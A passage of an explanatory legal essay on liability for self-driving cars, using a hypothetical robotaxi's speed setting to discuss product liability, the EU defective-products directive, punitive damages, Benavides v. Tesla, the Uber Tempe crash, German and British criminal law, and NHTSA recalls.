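Smith was less worried and concluded that existing product liability law was probably compatible with automated driving. A taxi service can also recover its liability costs gradually through fares, whereas a company that sells cars has to include uncertain future liability costs in the sale price.

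### One manoeuvre or the whole system

A company with an excellent safety record would rather have the court judge its driving system as a whole. Geistfeld argued in a 2017 law review article that manufacturers should be able to meet the design standard through premarket testing, for example by showing that the system is at least twice as safe as ordinary cars. He would still allow a negligence claim if the designers gave bystanders less consideration than they gave customers, a claim close to the child's complaint about the 24 seconds.

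Courts have usually looked at a product's particular features rather than its overall effect on safety. Vaccines, airbags and antilock brakes have improved public safety but, as Marchant and Bazzi point out, have also led to extensive liability. The maker of an airbag that saves thousands of people can still be liable if the airbag inflates too violently and a gentler one would have protected people just as well.

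The Restatement's comment about overall safety seems to call for comparing the taxi as it is with the same taxi after the proposed change. The court would count every crash that the change would cause or prevent, including crashes unlike the child's. Advantages that both versions share, such as never driving drunk, would make no difference. This is fairer to the company than judging a single manoeuvre, but the company still couldn't excuse an unnecessary danger by showing that its taxis are safe on average.

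Few court decisions apply these tests to automated driving, partly because companies have settled. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company settled with her relatives within two weeks. The car's sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, but Uber had disabled an automatic braking system. Her family could have pointed to that system as an unusually good alternative design, since it was already in the car. General Motors also settled with a motorcyclist who hit one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco, although the police blamed only the motorcyclist.

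### What people expect of a driverless car

Some states use a different test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect. Courts have often found this test unsuitable for complex technology that ordinary consumers don't understand. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safely the product should have performed.

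Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a taxi shouldn't drive into a stationary fire engine. The parked-cars case is less clear, because most people know a car can't stop instantly from 30 mph and often see cars pass parked vehicles at that speed. Outside a school in the afternoon, though, parents probably expect a driverless taxi to slow down as a careful driver would. They may expect even more if the company has advertised its cars as safer than human drivers.

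Jurors applying this test don't have to decide what 24 seconds are worth, which helps the family if people expect cars to drive cautiously. But in a city where people are used to assertive taxis, they may expect less safety than jurors would require if they compared the car with a better design.

The child didn't buy the car or pay for a ride, but American courts generally let bystanders bring product liability claims. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's highest court reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than buyers, because buyers at least have a chance to inspect the product.

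For the same reason, a warning doesn't cure the defect. Passengers might see a notice in the taxi's app that the car drives assertively, but the child never would. Under the Third Restatement, even a clear warning to the user doesn't replace a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. Warnings matter more with driver assistance, where a person has to know when to pay attention, but they may still not protect the company from liability when someone outside the car is hurt. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Florida held Tesla one-third responsible for the death of a woman standing beside a parked vehicle, although Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive.

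### Software, services and updates

American product liability law applies mainly to tangible things, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers standalone software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This uncertainty matters less for a self-driving taxi, because its software is part of a car and a court would probably treat the two as one product.

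The bigger difficulty is that strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. A company that builds its own taxis and keeps them sells only rides, so it could argue that it provides a service and should face only a negligence claim. If another company supplied the driving software, the family could bring the product claim against that supplier.

American courts usually judge a product as it was when the manufacturer sold it. This works badly for a car whose software changes every month, because the manufacturer could sell a cautious car, make it more aggressive a year later and defend the original design in court. It makes more sense to treat each release as a new design and judge the one that was running at the time of the crash.

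### The European Union's new directive

European law will soon settle several of these questions. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text, which the European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products* matches, covered only products marketed after that date, but a correction moved the start a day earlier.

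Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that makes a product for its own use. The directive also covers products that a business puts into service without selling, so a taxi operator isn't exempt just because it sells only rides.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider what the public at large, including people on the pavement, may expect. The directive lists circumstances to take into account, and several are relevant to the taxi.

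| Circumstance | How it applies to the taxi |
|---|---|
| Design and technical features | These include the setting that makes it choose 30 mph |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | It will pass parked cars where children step out |
| Ability to keep learning | The manufacturer remains liable if the car develops harmful behaviour |
| When the manufacturer gave up control | It may not have done so, if it can still send updates |
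| Safety requirements and recalls | Breaking a safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, but a recall alone cannot |

The directive doesn't require the family to propose an alternative design, though European courts may still consider one. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted a similar definition in the old rules. The court considered which safety measures were technically possible and whether the manufacturer could reasonably have been expected to take them, given their costs and benefits. A court using that approach could consider the 24 seconds too.

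A product isn't defective solely because a better product, or a better version of its software, exists. February's release would be useful evidence, but the family would also have to explain why the public was entitled to expect driving that cautious. They might point to the company's own safety claims, the road rules or the habits of careful drivers near schools. A warning in the app would be no more of a defence than in America, because under the directive manufacturers can't make a defective product safe by listing its dangers.

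One successful case could help other victims, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, without examining the individual unit. This rule should apply well to a fleet in which thousands of taxis run the same software release, although judges will have to decide whether different releases belong to the same series.

### Getting the evidence in Europe

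The family must still prove that the taxi was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. But once they have presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents and present complicated evidence in an easily understandable form. For example, a short table of expected collisions at 25 and 30 mph would be more useful to a judge than thousands of unexplained parameters. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets.

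If the company fails to disclose the evidence it is required to, the court must presume that the taxi was defective. The court must also presume this if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the crash, or that the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, including a rule about recording data.

The presumption about malfunctions fits a software bug better than a deliberate choice to accept more risk. A taxi that accelerates towards a red light has obviously malfunctioned, but one that passes parked cars at the speed limit has done what its designers intended. A setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit would be easier to challenge. German law requires driverless vehicles to be capable of obeying traffic rules on their own, so the family could argue that such a setting breaks a mandatory safety requirement.

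Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The directive's introductory text cites machine learning as an example of complex technology, and victims can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. They may therefore find it easier to sue over a learned policy than over a cost function that an expert can read. The company can challenge every presumption with its own evidence.

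### Why a knowing trade need not be proved

Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The family doesn't have to prove that anyone knowingly traded safety for time, because the 30 mph setting would be just as dangerous if an engineer had typed it by mistake.

Evidence that the company knowingly accepted the added risk can still help a claimant. A simulation report comparing the two speeds may show that the company had a safer setting available that would have spared the child. The directive also preserves fault-based claims under national law, where the company's knowledge matters directly. These claims may cover losses that the directive excludes, such as damage to a van used only for work. In the United States, proof that the company knowingly accepted the risk can also support punitive damages.

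A company that knew of the danger also can't use the state-of-the-art, or development risk, defence. This protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The company's own ignorance isn't enough, so it would gain nothing by never simulating children who step into the road. Anyone can calculate the stopping distances in the parked-cars example, so the defence would fail there.

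The defence is more plausible when a learned system does something strange that no known test could have revealed. But the directive's introductory text states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the defence with that statement.

### When an update makes a new product

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The directive doesn't allow this defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, such as an update. The company that doubled the delay penalty in March therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that the taxi was safe when it entered service. A manufacturer can also be liable for not providing an update the car needed to stay safe, although the directive doesn't oblige companies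 to issue updates. Under the German law, private owners who don't install a safety update may be partly at fault for their own injuries, according to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*.

Cars that entered the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies a car could bring it under the new ones, because the modified car counts as a new product. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, an update counts as a substantial modification only if it both changes the car's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

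Doubling the penalty for delay clearly increases the risk, but the company could argue that it always expected to adjust such settings. If a court agreed, a taxi that entered service in November 2026 could stay under the old rules for years, while an identical one from January 2027 would fall under the new rules. The date also affects how long victims can sue, because the right to compensation normally expires 10 years after a product enters the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period.

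### Which countries have adopted the directive

National parliaments must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

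Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, a ministry draft had gone through consultation, but by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to add a presumption of defect that the legislature hasn't yet enacted. The family of a child hit in Vienna could therefore have a harder case than a similar family in Munich, even if the taxis were identical.

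National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-the-art defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to rely on the presumption for complex cases. It is unclear whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

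Britain left the European Union before the directive was adopted and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules. A British family could use a similar definition of a defect and wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but it couldn't rely on the directive's new presumptions.

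## Conscious disregard: punitive damages and criminal guilt

A company that loses a negligence or product liability case has to pay for the child's injuries. To punish the company as well, the family or a prosecutor usually has to prove something worse. American claims for punitive damages often require proof of conscious disregard, which means knowing about a serious danger to others and going ahead anyway.

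For punitive damages, California's statute requires "despicable conduct" with wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. An officer, director or managing agent of the company must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Florida allows punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct requires the company to have known that injury to the claimant was highly probable, which would be hard to prove when each child in a city faces a tiny risk. Gross negligence is carelessness so extreme that it amounts to conscious disregard for, or indifference to, other people's safety. Both states require clear and convincing evidence, whereas a claim for compensation need only be more likely true than not.

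The taxi company chose 30 mph deliberately, but to win punitive damages the family must also show that the people in charge understood how serious the danger was and had no good reason to leave it in place. On the earlier figures, slowing down on the riskiest streets would prevent harm worth about 30 times its cost. A manager who saw those figures and kept the faster setting would have great difficulty defending that decision. On the other streets, slowing down would cost far more than the harm it prevented, so a manager who knowingly accepted the danger there could defend the decision.

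The family's case would be stronger if the company had overruled its own safety engineers, ignored a regulator's warning or hidden the figures. Any of these acts would make it harder for the company to argue that it weighed the danger in good faith.

### The Ford Pinto

In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978, the jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford* awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

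Many people remember the case for a memo in which Ford supposedly calculated that paying for burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The memo is real, and it contains this calculation:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
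| **Benefit** | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost** | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | **$137.5 million** |

But the calculation was about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not about the Pinto's tank. As the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), Ford's engineers wrote the memo in 1973 to oppose a safety rule that NHTSA was considering. The memo covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States, including other manufacturers'. It estimated costs to society, not the damages Ford might have to pay, and used NHTSA's figure of $200,000 for each death. The judge in *Grimshaw* did not let the jury see the memo.

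Even so, the appeals court held that the evidence against Ford could support a finding of conscious disregard. The jury heard that crash tests had shown the Pinto's fuel tank to be vulnerable and that improvements would have cost about $4 to $15 a car. It also saw a 1971 company review that recommended delaying fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

The memo's conclusion also depended heavily on valuing a life at $200,000. That is about $1.4 million in 2024 dollars, a tenth of USDOT's current figure. At USDOT's figure, avoiding the 180 deaths would be worth about $2.5 billion, while the vehicle changes would cost roughly $1 billion in today's money. A company using the same method today would therefore support the rule.

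### How jurors and judges react

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for this kind of analysis. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker whose design had led to fatal fires. In some versions, the company had not compared the costs and benefits of a safer design. In others, it had compared them and decided the change was too expensive. The value the company placed on a life varied among the versions with a comparison.

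Participants tended to award more punitive damages against companies that had done the analysis. They also awarded more when the company had used a higher value for a life, even though a higher value gives more weight to safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which the company's number pulls people's own figures towards it. Jurors may also want the penalty to exceed the value the company put on a life. If that value was $1 million, a $5 million award might seem a clear rebuke, but if it was $5 million, they would have to go higher.

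The psychologist Robert MacCoun challenged Viscusi's conclusions in a reply the same year. Jurors have a sensible reason to treat an analysis as evidence against a company, since it proves that the company expected people to die. A company that never did the calculation may only have been careless. That difference doesn't explain why a higher value for a life led to larger awards, because the company knew about the deaths whichever value it used. But Viscusi's participants answered alone, while a real jury would hear both sides and discuss the case.

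Marchant and Bazzi expected jurors to be particularly harsh on self-driving cars and award punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, than in past cases against carmakers. Their reasons include hindsight, fear of unfamiliar dangers, and dislike of companies that weigh costs against safety, exaggerate how safe their products are or keep secrets. They thought a good overall safety record and compliance with official standards could make jurors more sympathetic.

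Judges may not correct for these reactions. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) ran two experiments with a total of 967 American trial judges. In the first, judges assigned more responsibility for an accident to a self-driving vehicle than to a human driver in identical circumstances. In the second, they awarded more compensation when a self-driving vehicle had caused the injury, although the injury and the defendant were the same.

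The first result might reflect a belief that a machine should drive better than a person. The second is harder to defend, because a broken leg does the victim the same harm whoever was driving. Neither experiment measured punitive damages. Judges decide whether a claim for punitive damages reaches the jury and whether an award is too large.

### Protecting honest analysis

These findings worsen the dilemma that honest testing creates for the taxi company, because an estimate of how many children each setting will injure could become the most damaging document at a trial. Its engineers might respond by writing vague reports, or by sending every safety question through the company's lawyers to try to keep the answers confidential. Either response would make it harder for colleagues to notice a bad setting.

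In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi proposed giving companies legal protection for their risk analyses if they value lives properly. General Motors had taken years to recall cars with a deadly ignition fault, and he blamed the courts' hostility to risk analysis for the company's failure to think systematically about safety. He recommended a value of $9.1 million per statistical life, far more than companies had used.

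A safe harbour of this kind could shield a company from punitive damages while leaving it liable for compensation. To prevent abuse, it should apply only if the company considered the obvious alternatives, gave its figures to a regulator and acted on the result. The taxi company would then be protected for driving at 30 mph on ordinary streets but not near schools, where its own figures support slowing down. Someone independent would also need to check the estimated crash rates, since a company could justify almost any speed by assuming that children rarely step into the road.

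Less ambitious reforms could help too. A judge could tell jurors that comparing costs and benefits isn't wrong in itself, and that they should ask whether the company did so honestly. In Kansas, the jury decides whether to allow punitive damages and the judge then sets the amount, which should reduce anchoring. Several states restrict punitive damages against makers of drugs that a regulator has approved. The argument for giving robotaxi companies similar protection is weaker if the regulator has never examined the speed setting.

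### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest test of these ideas so far concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Tesla's alleged fault was letting drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, which would trade safety for wider use of the product rather than for speed.

Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts before trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but he overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and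 seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's rival system already did this by geofencing, or using the car's location to decide where a feature will work. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla avoided fixing the problem so that its cars could collect more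 data, which would improve the product and increase profits.

Tesla had a substantial defence. McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. The car had displayed a message that it would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

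Bloom dismissed two of the four claims but let the jury consider defective design, failure to warn and punitive damages. She reasoned that a jury could find reckless disregard for human life because there was evidence that Tesla had been warned, could have geofenced the system and had refused to. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, finding that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because its record had less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have done.

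Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports. Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

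The jury had to consider Tesla's wealth as well as its knowledge and misconduct. The law firm Hanson Bridgett argues that the award was not excessive for a company worth about $1 trillion. The award was 0.02% of that value, though the firm mistakenly gives a figure a hundred times smaller.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

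In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when a manufacturer met industry standards or tried to reduce the danger, or when someone else was mainly to blame. It notes that Florida's courts require recklessness equivalent to manslaughter in cases about defective cars. These are good reasons for caution, but they shouldn't be absolute rules, because an industry can share a bad practice, as the tugboat owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*, and a company can improve its warnings while refusing a more effective fix.

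The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups warn in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features. They also point out that one of the plaintiffs' proposed improvements, automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane, could make cars brake for things that aren't there and get hit from behind. This trade-off is real, but it doesn't apply to geofencing, which doesn't make the car brake.

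Even if Tesla stays liable, the amount of punitive damages could change. Florida normally limits them to three times a claimant's compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's 33% should count, because otherwise a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. It also argues that when compensation is this large, the US Constitution may bar punitive damages that exceed it.

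| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 |

The dispute over shares would matter less for a driverless taxi, because no driver would bear 67% of the blame. If the company were wholly responsible, it would owe the full $129 million in compensation, and $200 million in punitive damages would be well under three times that amount.

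The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). In September, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, avoiding another jury trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors have been reluctant to use it against companies that develop self-driving cars. In the leading example, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel.

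According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It was also not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and give the safety driver time to take over. But the car didn't alert Vasquez until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

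The delay was a deliberate trade of safety for fewer unnecessary stops, but it was only one cause of Herzberg's death. If the car had braked immediately, at the rate assumed for the taxi in the parked-cars example, it would probably still have hit her, but at 10 to 20 mph. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the crash with the emergency braking that Uber had disabled, and the car avoided her in 17.

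The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and failing to guard against their complacency, and it attributed these failures to a weak safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one several months before the crash.

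In March 2019, the prosecutor reviewing the case announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

That outcome seems hard to reconcile with the NTSB's criticisms. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and her personal fault was obvious enough for a jury to understand. But Uber had designed a system that relied on her in an emergency without alerting her to it. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have had to prove a gross departure from reasonable care, connect it to the death and attribute it to the company, perhaps by combining the decisions of several teams.

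American law does allow such prosecutions. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto in 1978, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. Prosecutors have had more success prosecuting companies for dishonesty. In 2024, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, admitted giving federal regulators a false report about a crash in which its car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The taxi company's managers might therefore face more legal danger for hiding their collision figures than for choosing 30 mph.

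### Permitted risk in Germany

German courts don't award punitive damages, so a family that wanted someone punished would have to rely on criminal or regulatory law. German criminal law applies only to individuals, but regulators can fine a company up to €10 million for its managers' intentional crimes and also take the profits it made from those crimes. If the child died, an engineer or manager could face up to five years in prison for negligent killing.

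The main defence would be permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). Society allows some dangerous activities, such as driving, because they are useful. Someone who keeps the danger within accepted limits doesn't breach the duty of care, even if they know the activity will sometimes kill people. The legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf applied this idea to a 2012 crash near Aschaffenburg. A driver lost consciousness after a stroke, and the lane-keeping system kept the car on the road into a village, where it killed a woman and her child. Hilgendorf argues that a manufacturer isn't negligent if the system is useful and the company has done what it reasonably can to reduce the danger.

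The doctrine permits only some of the risks that come with a useful product. Traffic rules, technical standards and official approval help show which ones, but a manufacturer must also take reasonable precautions and respond to new evidence. The taxi company could probably defend driving at 30 mph on an ordinary street. It would have much more trouble defending that speed near a school, where slowing down adds little time to a trip, even if the speed limit there was also 30 mph.

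The prosecutor must also show that careful conduct would have prevented the death. In a 1957 case, a lorry driver overtook a drunk cyclist too closely and killed him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not hold the driver responsible for the death, because the cyclist might well have swerved under the wheels even if the lorry had kept a proper distance. Similarly, if a taxi killed a child who stepped out 10 metres ahead, the engineers could argue that an impact at 18 mph might have been fatal too.

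If the risk wasn't permitted, knowing about it could lead to a much more serious charge. Under German law, a person can intend a death without wanting it if they recognise that it may happen and accept it (conditional intent). Someone who seriously trusts that nobody will die is only negligent. In 2020, the Federal Court of Justice upheld a murder conviction for a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin at up to about 170 km/h, ignored red lights and killed a motorist.

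A fleet manager who had calculated that a child would probably die within a few years could hardly claim to have trusted that no child would. But the danger on each trip is tiny, unlike that of a street race, and the manager would be trying to run an acceptably safe transport service. A murder charge therefore seems far-fetched unless the car's setting was grossly dangerous. Criminal guilt would depend mainly on whether the law permitted the risk. If it did, knowing the statistics would not make the manager a criminal.

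### Corporate manslaughter in Britain

British law can punish the company itself. Before 2007, prosecutors in England usually had to find a senior individual who was personally guilty of manslaughter and could be identified with the company, which made large companies particularly hard to convict. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, and 193 people died. The prosecution of its operator collapsed, although an official inquiry had found carelessness throughout the company.

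Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is instead guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of a duty of care, and if senior managers' decisions were a substantial part of that breach. A breach is gross if the company's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. In Scotland the offence is called corporate homicide. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and courts can also order the company to correct the problem and publicise its conviction.

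A gross breach does not require conscious disregard. Senior managers' failure to ask how often the taxis would hit children could itself be part of the breach, so avoiding a written analysis would be a poor strategy. Jurors may also consider whether the company's attitudes and accepted practices encouraged the failure. A manager's repeated demands for quicker trips could therefore matter even if nobody had written down the expected number of deaths.

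The Act applies only when someone dies. If the child survived, prosecutors might turn to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires businesses to protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted similar wording to require a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This gives safety more weight than the Hand formula does. Slowing the taxi on ordinary streets would cost 12 times as much as the harm it prevented, so the company could probably justify not doing it there, but it could not use that justification near schools.

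British companies can also face exemplary damages, the equivalent of punitive damages, in a few situations. One is when the defendant calculated that its profit from the wrong might exceed the compensation it would have to pay, a category the House of Lords recognised in *Rookes v Barnard* (1964). A company could fit that description if it knew its taxis were unreasonably dangerous but expected the extra fares to cover the claims, though it would not if it had made a reasonable mistake in trying to balance passengers' time against children's safety.

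The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false or misleading safety information, and a more serious offence if this leads to a death or serious injury. A company that disclosed its 30 mph setting and the expected collisions would avoid those charges, but it could still be prosecuted for manslaughter if the setting was grossly dangerous.

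## When a safety regulator treats the trade as a defect

Courts usually get involved only after someone is hurt. NHTSA can press a company to change a dangerous setting before that happens, and it doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or knew about the danger.

### What makes a risk unreasonable

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect. The Act defines safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury in an accident. Because the definition covers design, a car can have a safety defect even when it works exactly as its engineers intended. In 2016, NHTSA confirmed that its authority extends to automated driving software.

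Congress didn't require accident-proof cars, and the word "unreasonable" leaves room to weigh a danger against the cost of removing it. In 1975, a federal appeals court considered a case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, often because owners had overloaded them. It held that vehicles are defective if a significant number of them fail in normal use, including misuse the manufacturer should expect. Two years later, the same court found an unreasonable risk in steering parts that broke on old Cadillacs, although the company argued that most failures happened at low speed and few people had been hurt.

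Expected misuse matters for driver assistance because designers know some drivers will stop paying attention. Tesla recalled cars over Autopilot in December 2023, and NHTSA (2024) lists the recall's subject as "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse".

Based on the earlier figures, NHTSA would have a good case against the taxi's 30 mph setting near schools but a weak case against it on other streets. The agency could act before a taxi hit a child.

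The manufacturer usually decides whether its vehicles have a safety defect. Once it concludes in good faith that they do, it generally has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must offer owners a free remedy. If it refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing the company's side. The company can then fight the order in federal court, where the government has to prove the defect. General Motors won such a case in the 1980s over the brakes on its X-cars, but companies rarely take a dispute to court.

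### From complaint to recall

An investigation can end at any of these steps, and a company can announce a recall during any of them.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Complaint or petition | Anyone can report a problem or formally ask for an investigation |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA gathers reports and demands records from the company |
| Engineering analysis | Investigators study the suspected defect in more depth, often before deciding whether to seek a recall |
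| Recall | The company files a report on the defect, the danger and the remedy |
| Recall query | NHTSA checks whether the recall solved the problem |

The power to demand records is especially useful for finding out whether someone chose a behaviour. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for every relevant test and simulation, the reason for each relevant software change, and Tesla's assessment of how each change affected safety. A similar request to the taxi company would uncover the doubled delay penalty and the simulation report the manager received. A company that fails to answer fully risks penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

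### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a "rolling stop" feature to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software, which is driver assistance despite its name. The feature let a car roll through an all-way stop, where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, lists the conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

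This was plainly a design choice, since Tesla set seven conditions for when the feature would operate. Tesla's filing gives no reason for the feature, but the feature would have saved a few seconds at each junction and made the car drive more like a person.

Tesla could have made a reasonable safety argument for it, since a car travelling at 5.6 mph stops in about 1.7 metres, assuming the reaction time and braking of the taxi in the parked-cars example. But a short stopping distance helps only if the software detects the person in front of the car, and a full stop gives it more time to detect someone it missed at first.

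NHTSA met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature. The next day, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and switch it off with a software update. After 15 months of use, the company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it, so the recall rested on the added risk alone. Tesla didn't estimate that risk in its filing, so other companies can't learn from the case how much danger NHTSA would accept to save a few seconds. But the case does show that a company can't rely on a clean crash record to protect a feature designed to break a traffic law.

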